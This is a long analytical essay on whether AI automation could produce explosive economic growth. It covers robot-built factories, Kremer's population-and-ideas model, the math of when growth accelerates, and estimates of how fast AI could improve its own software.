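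The same goes for Hanson's argument from history. He estimated that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the industrial one doubles every 15, a 60-fold speedup, and that the earlier shift from hunting to farming sped growth up about 250-fold. A third jump of similar size would bring doubling times of between three weeks and three months. (The article gives a week to a month, which doesn't match its own multipliers.) Two past transitions, one of them prehistoric, are limited evidence for this projection.

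### Factories that build factories

The production function we have been using lets owners replace equipment with workers without limit, a flaw that matters most when machine workers are very cheap. At $5,000 a worker, the best mix gives each one only $2,700 of other equipment, compared with $450,000 per worker today, and nobody can run a steel mill with so little. For a better estimate, we have to work out what physical things an automated economy must copy in order to double.

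Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) use the term "industrial explosion" for this process, in which robots build factories that build more robots and more factories. In their account, it begins before robots are common, with AI systems directing human workers. In a 2023 interview, Shulman described a similar path in which existing factories make the first robots, which then expand production.

The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with the American government's input-output tables, which list what each of 398 industries buys from all the others, and adds data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. He then finds the mix of industries that can all expand at the same rate, with every product going back into production. The mathematician John von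 Neumann showed that this mix gives the fastest growth an economy can sustain. It includes a large share of machinery, metals and construction, and almost no restaurants.

To replace people, Binder adds robots at $30,000 each and computing at $425,000 per server, assuming 2017 production methods. A robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and a server replaces about 130. That comes to about $11,000 for each manual worker replaced and $3,300 for each office worker. A robot would earn back its price in six weeks, but this is a poor guide to how quickly the economy can double, because doubling also requires copying the mines, power stations and machine-tool plants that robots depend on.

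Binder estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if everything is reinvested and factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for construction delays and costlier mining and energy. If people consume as much as economists' usual assumptions about patience imply, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder considers these results in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later part of the series, argues that the true growth rate would be higher because production without people needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems.

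Binder's approach and our formula give similar results when workers are expensive. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, he finds that the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's rate of factory use. Our formula gives 2.4 years at the equivalent $108,000 a worker, with everything saved. The results differ when workers are cheap. In our formula, growth rises without limit as P falls, but Binder finds that even free labour would speed growth up only slightly, because factories take time to produce more factories. If he is right, once a machine worker costs around $10,000, making minds cheaper or faster can add little more to this kind of growth.

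### The cost of starting quickly

Doubling every year applies to an economy that already consists of robots and machine-tool plants, which today's does not. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Their production doubles every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. The world also made 570,000 robotic arms that year, a more mature product whose production takes about eight years to double.

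Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to be practically unlimited. One rough guide from past shocks is American fighter plane output, which grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

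If the shock came at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, 10 million humanoids a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers annually, compared with the billions of people who do physical work. But their estimate covers only the opening years of an industrial explosion, because it leaves out the mechanism that drives one, which is robots helping to build more robots.

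Binder (2026) accepts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that growth would start slowly. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction crews, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Total output would take several years to double for the first time.

How much a price rise like this slows growth depends on the starting price. If a rush to invest doubled the cost of a machine worker in Case B, the growth rate given by our formula would fall from 8.2% to 1.6%. If the cost doubled from $5,000, the rate would fall from 71% to 42%. A slow start, however, doesn't lower the eventual growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*'s model of the transition. In that model, investors divert some fraction of the existing economy's output into a new, fully automated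 sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Halving that fraction only delays the sector's growth by about one doubling time.

Computer chips, which every machine worker needs, may be the weakest point in this reply. One commenter on Binder's series argued that extra spending may not speed up advanced chip production much, because the process is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build more plants to make up for the delays. But he conceded that he hadn't examined the industry in detail, and that the problem might not show up in his tables because they group chips into a larger sector. The question remains open.

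### Land, minerals and energy

People can keep building machines, but growth must eventually stop if an essential input is fixed in supply, as land is, and nothing can replace it. Trammell and Korinek accept this but doubt that growth will stop soon. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of world income, and that share isn't noticeably rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

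If land has an exponent of 0.05 and the other exponents shrink to match, output per dollar of wealth falls by 11% each time the economy grows tenfold. Growth in case B then slows from 8.2% to 6.2% after the first tenfold expansion and to 4.5% after the second, and stops when the economy is about 160,000 times its original size. These figures assume that technology is fixed and that machines can keep replacing land a little at a time, for instance by building upwards. If technology instead improves by 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives long-run growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy that runs on human labour.

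Exponential growth would use up the energy margin quickly, because a factor of five thousand is only a little over twelve doublings. An economy that doubled every year and used energy in proportion would be consuming all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface within thirteen years. The energy limit therefore does little to prevent an industrial explosion, but it greatly limits how long one could last.

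Binder examines the main metals and finds that copper supply is the most constrained of the common ones. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig about 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would push them towards 0.15%, which would take 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Somewhere near 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains in the rock, and the energy needed to extract it jumps by a factor of 100 or more. But aluminium is practically inexhaustible and can replace copper in most wiring, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. Since mining is only about 1% of output, even tripling its costs would barely slow the economy.

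Oil is a harder limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. An automated economy could burn coal and gas for much longer, with catastrophic effects on the climate, or switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, the switch would bring the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

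### Who would buy the output

Another commenter on Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. If people eventually have all the goods they want, why would anyone keep doubling the number of factories?

Consumer demand is nowhere near satisfied. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Not all output has to go to consumers, either. In a fast-growing automated economy, most of it is more machinery, which governments may want for its own sake. If two equal countries could each grow at Binder's maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industry of the second within two years. Binder expects such rivalry to defeat attempts at restraint, whether by regulation or by choice.

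That answer is convincing for the first few years, but output reaches ten times today's level after little more than three doublings. Beyond that, the argument relies on arms races or on wants that nobody has yet. Countries have agreed to limit some weapons, so rivalry doesn't guarantee unlimited investment.

Weak demand could also affect the growth figures through falling prices. Binder measures physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, because the price of anything robots make would collapse. Doubling the number of machines would then raise the value of what people consume by much less than double. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines can build machines unaided, but consumer goods still need human labour in the usual proportion. With our exponent of 0.35, an economy whose machinery doubled every year would see consumption rise by about 27% a year. That is nearly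 nine times the world economy's current growth rate, but just short of the threshold for explosive growth.

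## Growth when more minds produce more ideas

With fixed technology and a fixed price per machine worker, an automated economy grows at a constant percentage rate. Research can make that rate rise. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so a better way of making steel takes no more research to discover for ten thousand mills than for ten. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone in it can use all of them.

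If those ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people, those people produce still more ideas, even if nobody thinks any faster.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model on a million years of population estimates. He assumed, following Malthus, that population grows until people are living near subsistence again, however good their technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size.

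Suppose that output is

Y = A × N^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

where A is technology, N is population and T is land. (Kremer kept the exponents general, but thought one third a generous figure for land.) Since land is fixed, output per person is proportional to A / N^(1/3). For that to stay at subsistence, N has to rise as the cube of A, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. If each person adds g to the growth rate of technology, technology grows at g × N and population grows at

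3 × g × N.

So the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. When the population doubles, that rate doubles too, which makes the growth super-exponential.

Across Kremer's 37 periods, each extra billion people went with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and this straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave long periods more weight than short ones, the slope barely changed, but the share dropped to 62%. Here are some of his data points beside the line:

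| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth that followed | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Population and its growth rate could both have risen for some other reason, so Kremer also looked at societies that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the model is right, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, because they had more people from the start. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had 0.36 people per square kilometre, and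 had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had 0.026, and its people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance that the five regions would rank in technology in exact order of land area would be 1 in 120.

Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's equation, set to match the Old World, gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual population density. But the people in all five regions had much the same brains. Between 5000 BC and 1960, the growth rate of world population rose about sixtyfold, with no known change in how fast people could think.

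### How the loop broke

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to whatever technology can support, but real families can only have children so fast. As technology improved faster and faster, population growth could not keep up, and income per person began to rise. Kremer's fuller model adds that richer parents eventually have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Rising income therefore speeds up population growth at first and slows it later.

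This slowdown is part of the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extrapolated the earlier trend, apparently as a joke, to predict an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

After the demographic transition, ideas still raised output, but more output no longer meant more people. Even before then, biology limited how quickly the population could grow in response to higher output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, though machines that can replace human labour might remove this limit.

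### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated gradually over thousands of years or jumped a few times. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, favoured the gradual account as a starting point. He fitted an equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The equation lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and includes random shocks, such as plagues. In the fitted equation, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

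Roodman then checked how well the equation would have predicted each data point from the ones before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started in 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. All four points since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. A smooth curve with random noise therefore doesn't capture either the Industrial Revolution or the steadier growth of recent decades very well.

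Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead describes growth as jumping between phases. It fitted world output with three exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry) and adjustable transitions between them. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But having more adjustable numbers makes a close fit easier to get. The fitted industrial phase also has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12% a year, and the fit had it overtaking the older economy around 2020. Hanson expected that transition to be slow, but world growth of about 3% in 2026 shows no sign of it.

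Both accounts depend on very poor early data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an ancient trend, and thought a one-off transition explained the data at least as well.

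The early acceleration in Kremer's table is sensitive to his population estimate for AD 1. By his figures, population grew about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times his estimate, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted this point but replied that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that three exponentials fit this period badly. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, gives rough doubling times for world output. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, and the next five took 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the following one took longer still. In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*,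 Roodman argued that Garfinkel had tested too strict a claim, that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth would still reach infinity at a finite date if the rate kept rising as any positive power of the economy's size. He also granted that the acceleration may have come in episodes, and that they may all be over.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, when every mind was biological. Growth can therefore accelerate from a fraction of a percent to about 3% a year without faster minds. The historical record is much weaker evidence that Kremer's loop caused the acceleration, and it contains no example of a world economy growing at 30% a year.

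### The condition for acceleration

We can derive when the loop makes growth speed up. Let X stand for all reproducible inputs together, and F for the inputs that nobody can add to:

Y = A × X^γ × F^(1−γ)

If markets pay each input what it adds to output, γ (gamma) is the share of income that reproducible inputs earn. Suppose that people reinvest enough for X to double whenever output doubles, and that research effort L doubles too.

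Doubling X multiplies output by 2^γ. For output to double, technology has to supply the rest, a factor of 2^(1−γ). From the research equation, we know that doubling research effort can keep technology growing at an unchanged percentage rate until technology is 2^(λ/β) times better. If 2^(λ/β) is larger than 2^(1−γ), the extra research effort more than makes up for ideas having become harder to find by the time output has doubled. Technology is then growing faster than it was one doubling ago, and the next doubling takes less time. Growth therefore accelerates when

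λ/β > 1 − γ.

If λ/β is smaller than 1 − γ, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential.

Kremer's model is a special case in which people are the reproducible input. With γ at two thirds, growth accelerates if λ/β is above one third. After the demographic transition, people stopped being a reproducible input. That left only capital, so γ is about 0.35 and λ/β must be above 0.65 for growth to accelerate. If machines can do all the work and land earns 5% of income, γ is 0.95 and λ/β only has to exceed 0.05.

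Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They take a λ/β of 0.32 from the economy-wide estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020). If technology has grown at a steady percentage rate, L^λ and A^β must have grown at the same rate, so λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 0.32 means research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology.

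With that figure, doubling research effort is associated with a 25% improvement in technology. An economy with human labour needs a 57% improvement to keep its growth rate from falling, while one with machine labour needs only 3.5%.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a λ/β of 0.32 is enough whenever γ is above 0.68. Machines therefore don't need to do all the work. If capital's exponent is 0.35 and machines take over a fixed share of labour's 0.65, γ passes 0.68 when they do slightly more than half of all work, measured by wages. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the remaining human work is harder to replace than that, that share won't be enough.

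### How hard ideas are to find

Estimates of λ/β vary greatly with what counts as research and technology. Kremer combined his historical results with modern growth rates to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, a ratio of 2, which is six times the figure based on Bloom and colleagues. He treated the whole population as research effort and assumed that it grew by 1% a year while technology grew by 2%. Bloom and colleagues measured the effective number of researchers, which grew much faster because a rising share of people worked in research. Their measure is the better guide to what extra machine researchers would add, but it may miss people who invented things on farms and in workshops before research became a profession.

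Computer chips are an extreme example. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while density, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 20 times in four decades. That implies a λ/β of about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find and still come quickly enough for growth to accelerate, if research effort keeps pace with the technology. This figure is for chip density rather than economic output, so it can't replace the economy-wide one.

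Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues had inferred this because research effort had risen while productivity growth had not. Fort and colleagues measured ideas more directly, by matching patents to all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, even after adjusting for patent quality. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more in the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. Growth from other sources fell, possibly because firms were gaining less from one another's ideas.

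Patents cover only some ideas, and the firm-level estimates don't establish cause and effect. If Fort and colleagues are right, β is lower than Bloom and colleagues thought, so the condition is easier to meet. But then something else must have held growth back while research effort tripled, and it might also hold back an economy with machine researchers.

This uncertainty matters little for machine labour, because λ/β is far above the required 0.05 whether it is 0.32, 2 or 5. The result for human labour is sensitive to it, since 0.32 is below the required 0.65 but Kremer's ratio of 2 would exceed it. But the result for human labour also assumes that research effort doubles when output does, which is hard to sustain with human researchers. If output per person and researchers' wages both double, twice the research budget hires the same number of people.

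### What speed changes

The condition λ/β > 1 − γ doesn't depend on how fast a mind thinks or on the constant c in the research equation, which sets how quickly a given research effort produces ideas. If fast minds produce more ideas than slow ones doing the same total amount of work, c rises. A higher c makes growth accelerate sooner when the condition holds, but can't make it accelerate otherwise.

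To see how much sooner, take the Case B economy from the previous section, which grew at 8.2% a year with fixed technology. Let technology improve at 1% a year at the start, with λ at 1, β at 3.1, no limit from land and research effort rising in step with output. In Case C, suppose for illustration that faster thinking doubles c:

| Output growth per year | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
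|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 10% | 14% | 24% |
| Case C, with c doubled | 11% | 18% | 45% |

Growth passes 30% after about 22 years in Case B and 16 years in Case C, so doubling the pace of research brings explosive growth forward by about six years. The real effect of speed on c could be much larger or zero, depending on how well many slow researchers can replace a few fast ones.

Cost can make a bigger difference. In Case A, machine workers produce less than it costs to replace them, so people still do most of the work. Technology would have to become about 2.5 times better before a machine economy could grow on its own, and growth would then start to accelerate even with minds that run at human speed. Reaching that point would take 90 years if technology improved by 1% a year, but less than three if the price of a machine worker fell by 40% a year, the rate Zhu found for AI services of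 a given capability.

### Forecasts based on numbers of minds

The best-known arguments for explosive growth also rely on more minds, without assuming faster ones. The clearest example is Davidson's 2021 report, in which machines take the place of the extra people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively puts the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The figure of at least 10% quoted earlier was his overall probability.

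Erdil and Besiroglu's review presents three arguments for explosive growth and considers nine objections. The first argument is the loop. The second holds technology fixed and depends on the cost of building machine workers. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a dollar of hardware supplies about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, the hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000. At that price, their model gives growth above 30% if people save at least a fifth of output. The calculation counts total operations, so it would give the same answer for one fast mind as for many slow ones that together perform as many operations. It assumes software as efficient as the brain. The third argument is that automating many jobs within a few years would cause a surge in output, though perhaps a temporary one.

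They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and warn against confidence in either direction. They find the loop fairly convincing because such models also explain why growth accelerated when technology limited population, and why world growth stopped accelerating once population growth slowed. But they leave some room for theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers, in which case adding machine researchers might achieve much less.

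MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the progress made since 1925 had come ten times faster, people would have walked on the moon in 1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate on growth in the number of AI researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work that a unit of computing can do at a given level of ability grows about tenfold. Together these would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold a year. They mention that developers could use extra computing to give each AI researcher more serial reasoning time, but only as an alternative to running more AI researchers.

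We can check this with the research equation. Suppose technology currently improves by 1% a year, so that a century of progress makes it about 2.7 times better, and keep λ/β at 0.32. The time needed for that century of progress then depends on how fast total research effort grows and how much researchers duplicate one another's work:

| Yearly growth in research effort | λ = 1 (no duplication) | λ = 0.5 |
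|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 7 years | 10 years |

The claim holds up well under these assumptions. Even if AI models stopped becoming more efficient and only the amount of computing grew, a century of progress would take about a decade or less. But AI systems would first have to match the whole human research workforce, and their numbers would have to keep growing at these rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gains from larger and more efficient training to slow from more than tenfold a year now to about fivefold a year over the coming decade. The equation also treats research as if it were all thinking, but they expect much less acceleration in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

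### If research effort lags behind output

The condition for acceleration assumes that research effort rises in proportion to output, but it might not. The inventor of a useful idea usually captures only part of its value, because others copy it. Owners of machine workers may therefore earn more by using them in factories and offices than in laboratories. Governments might also restrict some kinds of research.

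Suppose research effort grows only a fraction θ (theta) as fast as output. Each doubling of output then raises research effort by a factor of 2^θ instead of 2, and the condition becomes

θ × λ/β > 1 − γ.

With λ/β at 0.32 and land earning 5% of income, θ has to be above about 0.16, so growth would still accelerate if research effort grew only a sixth as fast as the economy. If inputs in fixed supply earned 20% of income, θ would have to be above about 0.63, and a moderate shift of machine workers away from research could stop the acceleration.

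If research effort stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Growth would then eventually slow as land became scarcer, much as it did with fixed technology.

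## Growth in AI capability when AI improves its own software

Without better software, research effort in an economy that runs on machine workers can grow only as fast as people and machines can build more chips, factories and power stations. Better software lets an AI company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. If someone halves the computation needed for the same thinking, chips that ran a thousand AI researchers can run two thousand, all of whom can look for further ways to reduce computation.

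AI improving its own software is a feedback loop that could run much faster than those involving the whole economy, because nothing physical has to be built. But the loop only improves AI, which doesn't necessarily make economic output grow faster.

### The condition when computing power is fixed

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a given set of chips gets through in a year. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, research effort L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of technology in the research equation, c × L^λ / A^β, then becomes

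c × A^(λ−β)

with the number of chips absorbed into c. Better software speeds up research by supplying more researchers, which is the λ in the exponent, and slows it down by using up the easier ideas, which is the β. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

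r = λ/β > 1.

This is the economy-wide condition λ/β > 1 − γ with γ = 0. Only the software in the loop is reproducible, so all growth has to come from better technology. The threshold is therefore 1, instead of the 0.05 we found for an economy that can build its own workers.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The doublings last 3 months, then 2.8, then 2.6, and infinitely many of them fit into 3 / (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. Software can't improve infinitely, so the equation must fail before then. With λ at 0.4 and β still at 0.5, r is 0.8. Software then keeps doubling indefinitely, but each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

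| Gain in software efficiency | Time taken, r = 1.2 | Latest doubling, r = 1.2 | Time taken, r = 0.8 | Latest doubling, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 32-fold | 13 months | 2.3 months | 17 months | 4 months |
| 1,024-fold | 22 months | 1.6 months | 42 months | 5.6 months |
| About a millionfold | 34 months | 0.8 months | 125 months | 11 months |

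The paths are fairly close at first. After a year, software is about 23 times more efficient if r is 1.2 and about 12 times more efficient if r is 0.8. Even if progress keeps slowing, software can therefore become much more efficient before further gains become very slow.

### What the loop needs in order to start

The condition r > 1 does not depend on the AI researchers' serial speed or cost. Suppose the first systems able to do all of AI research are the human-speed minds of Case A, which need $500,000 of equipment per machine worker. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same work needs $50,000 of equipment, as in Case B. If the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the tenfold gain takes nine months at r = 1.2 and eleven months at r = 0.8. So the loop can begin without minds much more efficient than human ones, and may then produce them.

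Efficiency at the start does matter for the timing. If the first AI researchers did only a tenth as much work on the same chips, λ of 0.6 would make every doubling about four times longer. The first would take a year, and the accelerating series would end after 15 years instead of under four. (Human researchers would be working too, which would shorten the early doublings.)

Serial speed affects timing in the same way if it raises c. If thinking ten times faster doubled c, as we supposed earlier for Case C, the series of doublings with r at 1.2 would end after 22 months instead of 45. With r at 0.8, the first doubling would take six weeks, and each one after that would still take 7% longer than the one before.

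The loop requires AI that is good enough to do the research. Human speed and human cost may be sufficient, but if the AI couldn't judge which experiments are worth running, people would have to do that part, and L would no longer rise in step with A.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for a workforce of AI researchers. But people have been improving software for decades, and we can compare how fast it got better with how fast the effort behind it grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates made in this way, most of them by Epoch AI:

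| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to the frontier of AI, and its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

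Forethought thinks these numbers leave out a lot. Improvements in training a model multiply with improvements in prompting it, giving it tools or making it run faster, which might double r. Software advances also give AI new abilities, besides letting it do old tasks with less computing power, and counting those abilities might double r again. These adjustments lead to a best guess for r of 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, mainly because past researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not.

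On a ratio scale, the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 2 is 1, so the estimate hardly favours either outcome. The adjustments are also informed guesses. Most of the underlying data on AI concern the computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the computing needed to use one. Forethought calls accelerating software progress "at least decently likely" if AI automates all the research and nobody intervenes, which is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

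Full automation would give progress a one-time boost, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. In 2025, the computers used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended, each writing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that so many extra researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two. If λ is 0.6, that speedup would take only 6 to 20 times today's research effort.

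The push might arrive late, though, because the first systems that can do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce this thinking time soon afterwards. In their account too, the loop could begin with minds far less efficient than ours.

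They also calculate what would follow a one-month doubling. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software still becomes about 30 times more efficient within a year. These figures assume no duplicated work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.6, the series of doublings for r = 3 would end after about four months instead of under three.

### Loops through other laboratories, chips and money

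Our model simplifies the real loop by fixing the number of chips and treating all AI research as one enterprise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by a different route. In that model, a small gain in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but further improvements become harder to find as the easier ones get used up. The loop amplifies the gain if the boost to productivity is larger than the added difficulty. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change which of the two is larger. In our research equation, c works the same way.

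Burtsev shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. For example, each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 units of further improvement through that laboratory's own research. Each laboratory's gains would then shrink if it worked alone. But if each unit also led to 0.4 units at the other laboratory, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, it would produce 1.1 units in total, and the gains would grow.

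The same arithmetic applies to different kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps people design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The model adds an economic loop to this technological one, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning super-exponential, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

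An example with invented numbers shows how the loops add up. The amount of AI research work depends on the efficiency of the software, the performance of each chip and the number of chips. Suppose that work rises by 10%:

- Software, with an r of 0.7, can improve by 7% before its progress slows.
- AI does 5% of the work in chip research, so effort there rises by only 0.5%. But chips have a high return to research, which Forethought puts at about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, so they can improve by 2.5%.
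- Extra income from better AI pays for 1% more chips.

Together these raise AI research work by 10.5%, slightly more than the initial 10%, so growth accelerates. Software alone would have raised it by 7%, and software and chip design together by 9.5%. A little automation in other fields can therefore make growth accelerate, provided software is already close to the threshold and those fields have high returns.

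Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

The simulation takes the automation as given and doesn't estimate when AI will be able to do all software research, so the six years can't be counted from today. It also assumes that relationships fitted to past progress will still hold once AI does the work. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, which leaves open what happens if it doesn't. The result still supports the claim that a few loops, each too weak to sustain acceleration alone, can sustain it together.

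The economic loop can run within a single company before the whole economy grows. A company that sells better AI can spend the extra revenue on more chips. AI companies are already doing this, although investors still supply much of their money. A loop that runs through national output would probably take longer.

### How strong the loop is today

Fast progress is poor evidence that the loop has passed its threshold, so the feedback itself has to be measured. Burtsev points out that a company can progress quickly by adding people and chips, and that a loop only just past the threshold may look quite ordinary at first.

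*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attempts a first estimate of whether AI progress is in "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

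Whether each improvement in AI capability can lead to another of the same size depends on three quantities. The first is r, the ratio of the growth rate of AI software efficiency to that of the research effort put into improving it. It is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises the capability score by about 4.5 points, so one extra point requires about 15% more efficient software. With r at 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. The third is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort, which must be at least 15% to make the next one-point improvement possible.

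Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

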